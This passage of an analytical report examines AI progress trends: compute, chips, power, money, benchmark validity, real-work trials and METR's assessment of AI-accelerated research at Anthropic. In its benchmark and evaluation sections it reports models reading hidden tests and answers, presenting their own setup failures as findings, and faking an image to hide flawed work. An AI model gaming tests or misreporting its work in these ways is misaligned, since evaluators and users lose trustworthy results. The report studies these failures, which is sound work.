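Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 per cent and the recipe stays the same. λ/β is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when experimental compute rises by 1 per cent. Growth rates are logarithmic, so slowing from fourfold to twofold growth a year halves the rate.

To estimate γ, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a recipe. The time horizon rose with compute along a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes, with a slope of 0.454. An appendix puts λ/β at about 0.95 for OpenAI. With those values, the formula gives:

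| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| ×4 | ×3.4 | 7 months |
| ×3 | ×2.6 | 9 months |
| ×2 | ×1.8 | 14 months |
| ×1.5 | ×1.4 | 23 months |

The first row is close to METR's original trend. To forecast future progress, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which its compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under these projections, models reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls after the slowdown.

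The delays could be longer. The largest models in the two families did slightly worse than a straight line predicts. When the forecast allows for such diminishing returns, even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

The model also leaves out a feedback loop that could shorten them, in which AI researchers improve the software on a fixed stock of chips. It rules this out by assuming that experimental compute is the only limit on research. Adding human researchers makes little difference. If compute growth halved while hiring continued, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

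More immediately, the model assumes steady growth in the time horizon, but that growth has since sped up. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, yet METR's recent estimates put the horizon's growth at about tenfold a year. The original trend, a doubling every seven months, was about 3.3-fold a year. Reasoning training and other changes apparently increased what developers get from each unit of compute. Extended from GPT-5, the original trend would have reached 40 hours in early 2028, but GPT-6 Astra reached that by November 2026. If METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the horizon will reach one month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown, and the four-year delay will disappear.

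The link between compute and progress may hold even though the predicted dates were wrong. Halving compute growth could still halve growth in the time horizon, though from a higher starting rate. The model's main lesson is that a slowdown delays the milestones that developers haven't reached when it begins, so its effect depends heavily on when it starts.

### Chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an Epoch AI study of more than 500 systems, projects that if past growth continues, the largest system in 2030 will contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. Construction has kept up so far. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But a collection of Epoch AI's posts, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, includes a forecast that no site will be much larger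 than the record-holder, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, until the second half of 2027.

A company can also spread a training run over several sites, so the total supply of chips matters more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold annual growth in total capacity since 2022 included that surge.

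OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 15 to 20 per cent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Many of the rest ran such things as social media recommendations and smaller companies' models. How long the two can keep gaining depends on the gap between their growth and everyone's:

| Yearly growth of the two companies | Yearly growth of world supply | Time to go from 20% to 80% of supply |
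|---|---|---|
| ×4 | ×3 | 4.8 years |
| ×4 | ×2.5 | 2.9 years |
| ×3 | ×2.5 | 7.6 years |

The first row is Epoch AI's example from May, and the second uses the October figure. On those numbers, the two companies' compute could grow faster than the world's only until around the end of 2028, or an earlier date if Google, Meta and xAI also kept expanding.

Counting arithmetic operations may understate how fast the supply of computing is growing for some uses. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have better memory and connections, which matter when a model writes long answers. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model on practice tasks, so it should benefit too.

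### Power and places to build

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects capacity in the "low double digits" in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, and growth continues at the implied rate of 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI alone would need 75 gigawatts by the end of 2029. All AI computing worldwide currently draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

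More efficient chips provide more computing power for the same electricity, which is how OpenAI's computing power could grow fourfold a year while its electrical capacity grew threefold. Electricity supply is still a constraint, because power plants and grid connections take years to build.

Local opposition can hold up a data centre even when a company has the chips and the electricity. This matters most in the United States, where 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up. A company refused in one town can usually apply in another, so opposition is more likely to raise costs and cause delays than to set a firm limit on growth, unless whole states or countries refuse data centres.

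### Training data

Under the Chinchilla rule, model size and training text grow at the same rate, so each grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fourfold each year, the text needed doubles each year and is 32 times as much after five years. The web doesn't grow that fast, and the many developers who use more text than the rule suggests will run short sooner.

Better filtering has made up for some of the shortage, but most of the collections Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and a selection can be improved only so many times. They say pre-training progress would lose its main driver if text written by models turned out to be a poor substitute, but they did not test whether it is.

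Reinforcement learning needs less human text and more practice tasks, which are among the data that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages will slow progress without stopping it. This seems the most likely outcome for language models too, since the shortage of web text that worried Sutskever in 2024 has not so far prevented rapid gains. Data is probably a more serious limit for work whose results are hard to check.

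### Money

Chips and power stations already cost very large sums. Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. The big cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70 per cent a year. In June, Epoch AI projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep up the pace.

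If the leading developers used most of the world's AI compute, continued fourfold growth would require total investment to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. Just doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8 per cent of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

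Whether investors will pay for even part of this depends on revenue, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in three months. Todd calculated that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Chip rental prices, which normally fall by about 30 per cent a year, rose by 30 per cent in four months, a sign that demand for computing exceeded supply.

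By the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion and had hardly changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune. OpenAI says it is still growing rapidly. Two flat months matter more for OpenAI than for most companies because it planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, as much as its annualised revenue. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Companies in this position can triple their spending again only if revenue grows quickly or investors cover the difference.

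### Which limit comes first

Rising chip rental prices suggest that chip supply was the tightest limit in early 2026. Over the next few years, money is more likely to be the lasting limit. Manufacturers can build more factories and utilities can build more power stations if someone pays, but doubling investment every year soon takes a noticeable share of the world economy. The leading developers' compute growth will therefore probably fall well below fourfold a year sometime between 2027 and 2030. The date depends mostly on revenue, which nobody has forecast well. Anthropic's growth in early 2026 was probably the fastest ever for a company of its size.

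Compute would keep growing for some time after investment stopped rising. Suppose the computing power of chips sold each year had been growing 2.5-fold annually, and spending then stayed flat while computing power per dollar rose 30 per cent a year. If no chips were retired, the world's stock of computing power would grow 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third.

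The effect on AI progress is much harder to predict because efficiency growth is uncertain. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year and efficiency keeps growing tenfold regardless, effective compute will grow 15-fold a year, faster than in the worked example for OpenAI. If efficiency has been growing threefold and depends entirely on scale, effective compute will only double each year. Experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues, run on much larger models with modern data and post-training, could narrow that range. The companies that could afford to run them have published little on the question.

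## Are the gains general or confined to the tasks models are trained for?

More compute and better algorithms can keep raising scores without making models better at everything. Many of the gains since 2024 have come from reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a program can check, and most benchmarks consist of such problems. The fourth test is therefore whether models also improve at tasks that training did not target.

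### How an index can rise faster than general ability

Suppose an index averages ten benchmarks. Eight cover mathematics and programming, and two cover work that only people can judge. General improvements raise all ten by 6 points a year. Developers then begin training on checkable problems, which raises the eight by another 10 points a year and does nothing for the other two:

index growth = 6 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 points a year

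Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by the same amount as in this example, from 6 points a year to 14, when reasoning models arrived. The shares in the example are invented, and the real index is a statistical fit, not an average. But the ECI could have sped up this much even if progress outside mathematics and programming had not sped up.

Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, but these consist largely of mathematics and programming, which developers have worked hard to improve and where answers are easy to check automatically. It warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

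Scores can also rise without any gain in skill. *The Automated Understudy*, a critical essay on benchmarks from Notes from the Circus, describes how OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of fixing software bugs, in February 2026. OpenAI had found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the official solution or details of the problem's wording for some tasks. It recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which frontier models' scores rose from 23 to 80 per cent in eight months. In July it withdrew that recommendation because about 30 per cent of the tasks were faulty.

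METR had similar trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, which found ways to read hidden tests and answers. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

Poor results on other tasks don't prove that the gains are narrow, because a domain can be far behind software and still improve just as fast. If its time horizon is G times shorter, and both horizons double every d months, then

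lag in months = d · log₂(G)

With a doubling time of four months, a domain whose horizon is 100 times shorter is 27 months behind software, and it stays 27 months behind. The table compares it with a domain that improves half as fast:

| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, doubling every 4 months | 40 hours | 320 hours | 2,560 hours |
| Other domain, doubling every 4 months | 24 minutes | 3.2 hours | 26 hours |
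| Other domain, doubling every 8 months | 24 minutes | 68 minutes | 3.2 hours |

The two lagging domains look equally weak today, and only results from several generations of models can tell them apart.

### Unfamiliar conditions and messier tasks

The 2024 speed-up is most clearly missing from WeirdML V2, the programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. A program marks the code by how accurately it classifies data, so difficulty in checking answers can't explain why progress didn't speed up. If Epoch AI is right that recent RL has neglected tasks with few attempts and no outside tools, some of the recent gains depend on conditions that resemble training, even within programming. This evidence is thin, though, because the record from before reasoning models is short, and WeirdML scores did keep rising steadily.

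METR looked at a different kind of unfamiliarity, messiness. Its original tasks were tidier than most work because the model rarely had to economise on a limited resource, a single mistake seldom ruined the attempt, and nothing changed unless the model changed it. METR scored every task that takes a person a minute or longer on 16 such complications, which it called "messiness factors", and compared the messier half with the rest. No model succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result, since those tasks are closer to real software work.

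That figure describes models from early 2025 and earlier, when the longest time horizon was about an hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* also found that models did worse on messier tasks, but that success had risen at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves.

METR scores even its messier tasks automatically, which can miss a lot. Tests can confirm that a program works, but a colleague would also care whether other people could understand and maintain it. METR later found that models performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

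The most open-ended tasks come from METR's November 2026 update. In one, Kinniment and colleagues had models design new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, citing a report by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results show low ability on tasks that require judgement, but not how fast that ability is rising.

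### Trials on real work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's jobs. In February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his regular work for *How close is AI to taking my job?*, and they failed every task. By October, the trial had grown to 11 tasks and six models, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff marked each result against a list of what they would require from an employee, and a score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model.

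In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the answer-length limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

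In the November round, Hong found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82, although their ECI scores are about the same. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

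If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's leading model scored no higher in the second, despite a higher ECI score, while Anthropic's scored 17 points higher. A rise in the ECI can therefore come with a large improvement in real work or with none. But there were so few tasks that a handful could account for much of the difference.

The employee standard also hides progress, because a model fails a task if it misses a single requirement. If a task has ten independent requirements, a model that meets each one 65 per cent of the time will meet all ten in about 1 per cent of attempts. That figure rises to 14 per cent for a model that meets each requirement 82 per cent of the time, and to 60 per cent for one that does so 95 per cent of the time. Epoch AI has also removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 can usually do it in one try. If a trial drops tasks once models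 can do them, models will keep failing all the tasks that remain, however fast they improve.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers far more work. It estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks the company's researchers give them. The table adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rows for communication, analysis and research infrastructure cover broad categories, and the other rows cover specific kinds of task.

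| Work | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Whether a program can check the answer is evidently only one of the things that determine success. Code is easier to test automatically than communication, yet the agents did fairly well at communication and worst at one kind of coding, writing code that serves models. That code has to work inside a large existing system, and the tasks may also differ in length and difficulty.

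OpenAI also reports success by length of task. Between March and October, it rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's success curve can turn these figures into rough time horizons, if typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March | October | Doubling time |
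|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50 per cent horizon is far below the 40 hours or so reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks, but it doubled at a pace within the range of METR's estimates. The 80 per cent horizon hardly changed, which may explain why Naam, who compares horizons at 80 per cent success, finds that real work at OpenAI is falling further behind the forecasts. Agents became much more likely to finish long tasks, but on these figures they hardly became more reliable on short ones. Some of the remaining failures on short tasks may come from unclear requests or faulty tools, which a better model can't always overcome.

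This calculation extrapolates far from only two data points, especially for tasks as short as 15 minutes. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder tasks, the true growth was faster.

### Evidence that the gains are broad

Marcus objected in May 2026 that METR's chart covers only software development. A model with a 16-hour horizon on that chart may be unable to watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. METR's study of other domains partly answers this objection, because it found similar exponential trends elsewhere. The time horizons differed, though, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every four months, a domain with a horizon 1,000 times shorter than software's would be about three years and four months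 behind. But time horizons can only be measured on tasks that a model clearly passes or fails, so the study provides little evidence about work on which experts disagree.

Freelance work is a better test of open-ended tasks. The Remote Labor Index has 240 paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation and graphic design, worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's and count it as a success only if a client would find it at least as good. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best success rate rose from 2.5 to 16.1 per cent in eight months. The leader, Claude Fable 5, had been tested on only 218 projects, but its rate would be 14.6 per cent even if it failed the other 22.

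Models still fail most of these projects, but a more than sixfold increase is hard to explain if progress is confined to checkable problems. Some of the increase may come from the software around the models, since the evaluators gave the newer ones coding tools that could also operate graphical programs. The gains were also uneven. GPT-5.5 was only about 4 ECI points behind Fable 5 but completed 6.3 per cent of the projects, well under half of Fable 5's share.

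Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, which is why Ho and colleagues could summarise 38 benchmarks with a single number for each model. This is weaker evidence of general gains than it seems, because if newer models are better at everything, even unrelated skills will appear linked, just as children's height and vocabulary are linked because both increase with age. A stricter test compares models from about the same time. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 for software engineering. The 6-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two subject scores equals about five months of progress at the recent pace, while the whole index has risen 40 points since GPT-4. Mathematics and software engineering have stayed close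 together, but answers in both can be checked, so this doesn't show whether skills that are harder to check have kept up.

Games and puzzles extend the evidence beyond those two subjects, though a computer can score games as easily as mathematics. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its base difficulty. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation states that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, whose environments are meant to be unfamiliar. OpenAI's top score relied on the company's own supporting software, so it doesn't reflect the model alone.

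### What the mathematical results add

A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. Open problems in mathematics therefore avoid the difficulties that spoiled SWE-bench Verified, and AI solved many of them in 2026. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two of the best-known results.

The Riemann hypothesis, still unsolved that August, says that certain points of a function, called its nontrivial zeros, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least about 42 per cent of them do. An Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to work on the hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to it. The model produced more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty other agents and raised the proven share to more than 66 per cent. Human mathematicians then condensed the argument,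 and the proof checker Lean verified it.

In September, about ten thousand agents running an OpenAI model worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They proved that a solution can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The better-known version of the problem has no such force. OpenAI says the same model has resolved more than 100 other open problems across most areas of mathematics.

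These results show that the gains extend far beyond the problems with known answers used in training. Choosing which of 600 ideas to pursue also takes judgement that no program marks directly. But the final proof is either right or wrong, so the agents could try many approaches and discard the failures. Someone planning a company's strategy or a long medical study can't do that, because the results arrive slowly and have many possible causes. The mathematical results are strong evidence against memorisation, but much weaker evidence about tasks that lack a reliable check.

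Gusev and Bernal Neira tested groups of ordinary coding agents on subjects a little further from pure mathematics. They gave each group a topic, access to the literature and an instruction to make progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written notes, paper drafts and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take months. In a sixth area the agents could only propose laboratory experiments, which nobody had yet run.

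### Is the gap growing?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, argues that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and that understanding the problem fully would take much more work.

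One plausible reason for such a gap is that RL needs a score for every attempt, and accurate scores are hard to produce for open-ended work. When the Remote Labor Index tried replacing its human evaluators with AI judges, they gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its actual 3D model was flawed, which an evaluator could notice only by opening the 3D model. Training against a judge that missed this would reward the model for producing more fakes.

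But most of the evidence for a large gap between domains concerns the level of performance, and a gap can be large without growing. Whether it is growing also depends on the scale used. In the earlier table, the software horizon starts about 40 hours ahead of the domain that improves equally fast, and is 317 hours ahead a year later. The gap in hours has grown eightfold, but the other domain is still 27 months behind. A claim that the gap is growing needs evidence that this delay is getting longer.

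By that standard, the evidence is mixed. WeirdML V2 and OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon suggest that progress on some kinds of work has not sped up recently, although both use largely checkable tasks. The freelance results and the progress of Anthropic's models in Epoch AI's trial suggest the opposite, and both come from work that people had to judge. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that a measured limitation is evidence only about one model on one date, and that since 2019 later models have overcome such limitations within months. A large gap in performance is very likely, but the evidence doesn't establish that models are improving more slowly at open-ended work.

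Whether this work will fall behind may depend on how accurate the scores need to be. The Remote Labor Index's AI judges scored the work far too high, but they ranked the models in the right order. DeepSeek's training method compares attempts at the same question, so a judge that overscores every attempt equally would do no harm. A judge that overscores fakes more than real work would be a problem, and catching fakes requires hands-on use of professional software, which current models are weak at. Better computer use could therefore improve both the work and its scoring.

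## Is AI now speeding up its own development, and what do forecasters expect?

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. If a better model speeds up research, its successor arrives sooner and speeds up research further, so steady progress could accelerate. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explained Tom Davidson's early attempt to forecast its timing. A programming assistant hardly matters if it does 1 per cent of the work of creating a new AI, but it would matter if it did half. Davidson predicted that about three years would pass between AI that could do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

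### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Suppose researchers make an AI system 10 per cent better, and the better system helps them find a further 5 per cent. That 5 per cent helps them find another 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains add up to 20 per cent, twice what the researchers would have achieved unaided. If each round brings a fraction f of the round before, then

total gain = first gain × (1 + f + f² + …) = first gain / (1 − f)

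When researchers keep adding gains of their own at a steady rate, the same factor applies to the pace of progress:

| f | Long-run pace, compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | the same |
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 4 times |
| 1 or more | no steady pace, progress keeps accelerating |

The fraction f is the product of two quantities:

f = s · r

Here s is the percentage by which effective research effort rises when AI improves by 1 per cent, and r is the percentage by which AI eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 per cent. s rises as AI takes over more of the research, while r falls as ideas get harder to find and each improvement needs more effort. Progress accelerates without limit only if f reaches 1, and even then only until something else, such as chips, runs out. If r falls faster than s rises, the extra speed fades.

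Whitfill and colleagues estimated a quantity similar to r, for compute used in experiments, at about 0.95 for OpenAI. If that figure applied to research effort in general, each 1 per cent improvement in AI would have to increase research effort by slightly more than 1 per cent before the loop could accelerate on its own.

A company whose pace has doubled may therefore have a runaway loop or a loop with an f of 0.5, which doubles the pace once and then holds it there.

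AI can also make researchers much faster without making progress much faster, because they still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimated in spring 2026 that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, but AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. If progress rises as a fixed power of engineering speed, these estimates imply an exponent between 0.3 and 0.39, and engineering would have to be 6 to 10 times as fast to double the pace of progress.

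### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR staff studied the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw internal surveys, data on training and computing, and scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic employees.

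METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The calculation includes three internal models that finished training between July and October 2026, as The Indian Express reports. METR repeated it with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Almost every version gave a factor of about two, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

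METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence from outside the index. Most of the project's staff think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is wider than the index's confidence interval, which covers only statistical error, because it includes everything METR is unsure about.

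METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. 80,000 Hours adds that although a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, none of these can explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, though it considers that number very uncertain. That is a share of the increase, so if the pace has doubled, AI accounts for 40 per cent of the company's current progress.

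Outsiders can check little of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Even with the full evidence, researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

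Anthropic's published figures were lower than METR's, even though the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and might have wanted to look fast. In its August risk report, Anthropic said progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger security and monitoring once AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in a later filing for the share sale that it had crossed that threshold.

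### A jump or a continuing loop?

Ord objects that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for that, he puts the pace since October 2025 at about 1.4 times the old one. On his reading, the single jump accounts for up to half a year of progress at the old rate, but some acceleration remains. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were only the part Anthropic let it publish. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Outsiders can't see that evidence, so how much weight they give Shlegeris's reply depends on how much they trust METR.

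There is modest public evidence against a one-time jump. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it adds newer, unreleased models. If Anthropic had made one leap with Mythos Preview and then returned to its old pace, adding later models would have lowered the fitted slope, but the slope rose. However, the increase is small relative to the interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and one of the newer models could have had an unusually large training run of its own.

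The timing makes it harder to credit AI with the whole year's speedup. METR's fitted line gets steeper in October 2025, about when Claude could first write code unaided for hours. But Greenblatt estimated the following spring that AI was adding only 15 to 20 per cent to the pace. Anthropic also credited the gains in Mythos Preview to its human researchers and said they had no significant help from the AI models of the time (quoted in thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*). METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Most likely, human advances and a larger model raised the pace first, and AI assistance became the main cause during 2026. A fit with a single break, like METR's, can't show this change of cause.

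The AI-driven part of the acceleration would then be only months old, which is too short a record to estimate f. If AI's help had raised the pace to 1.8 times and progress had settled there, f would be 0.44, well below the threshold of 1, but nobody knows whether it has settled. 80,000 Hours reports that early in the year Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish, and that by August it did about a quarter, under human supervision. This suggests that s was still rising.

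A longer record will help to separate the possibilities. The table shows how much a company now running at twice its old pace would gain, in years of progress at the old rate:

| What happens to the pace | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to the old rate | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Stays at twice the old rate | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Doubles again over the year | 1.2 | 2.9 |

Six months would be enough to identify a one-off jump. Telling a steady feedback loop from a runaway one would take about a year, because their results differ so little at first.

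METR looked for anything likely to stop further progress within 12 months, including shortages of data, computing power or new algorithms, and found no significant obstacle. Its view of the obstacles changed several times as it learned more, so it has little confidence in that finding.

### How much of the help is bought with chips?

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal view by an OpenAI employee, distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In the weak kind, a technology is an important input into making more of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to produce iron. In the strong kind, a technology plans and develops its successor without people. The essay accepts METR's report as good evidence of the weak kind at Anthropic but finds almost no evidence of the strong kind. It points out that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and that human researchers probably did most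 of the specifying. METR's interviews support this, since staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

The same essay raises growth in inference compute as a rival explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but AI assistants run on inference compute, which every leading company has expanded enormously since 2024. An assistant that designs experiments, writes code and generates training data uses chips that its owner has to pay for.

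This affects how long the acceleration can last, though it is consistent with METR's attribution, since AI is still doing the work. If a doubled pace requires a rapidly growing number of agents, the limits on chips, power and money apply to these agents as much as to training runs. Those limits take effect later if better models do more research with the same chips. METR's public evidence isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

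### Public models and other companies

METR found the acceleration by comparing Anthropic with its own past, and other comparisons show a smaller one. The blog thezvi concedes that someone who looks only at released models can argue that Mythos Preview was a step up and that progress otherwise kept its old pace. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but, according to 80,000 Hours, was convinced by it.

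Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when compared with rival companies' models. Naam converted the Mythos Preview result to Epoch AI's scale and concluded that Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead, without any acceleration in the field as a whole. Greenblatt doubts that the analysis is meaningful. METR accepts that Anthropic may have been catching up, and adds that Anthropic's models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were.

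The frontier trend is consistent with Naam's view so far. The ECI record rose by about as much in the first half of 2026 as in the half-year before, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September was almost exactly on the line that Epoch AI had fitted to earlier reasoning models. A company that starts from behind can double its pace without making the industry record rise faster. But Anthropic has been at or near the front since June, so it can no longer gain by catching up. If it keeps improving at twice its old rate and releases what it builds, the industry record will have to rise faster too.

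Unreleased models could delay that sign, because the public sees only the best model a company has chosen to sell, which may be months behind the best one its researchers use.

METR's estimate could also be too high if Anthropic's earlier pace was slower than normal. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's text, lists reasons to think that growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 20 per cent faster than the measured one, the acceleration falls from 1.9 times to 1.6. The index also concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, and METR is less sure about broader work.

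The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen again shortly before METR finished, and the index has sometimes understated practical effects. For example, growth in mathematics scores has hardly sped up even though AI has been solving famous open problems.

### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported half that figure. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers.

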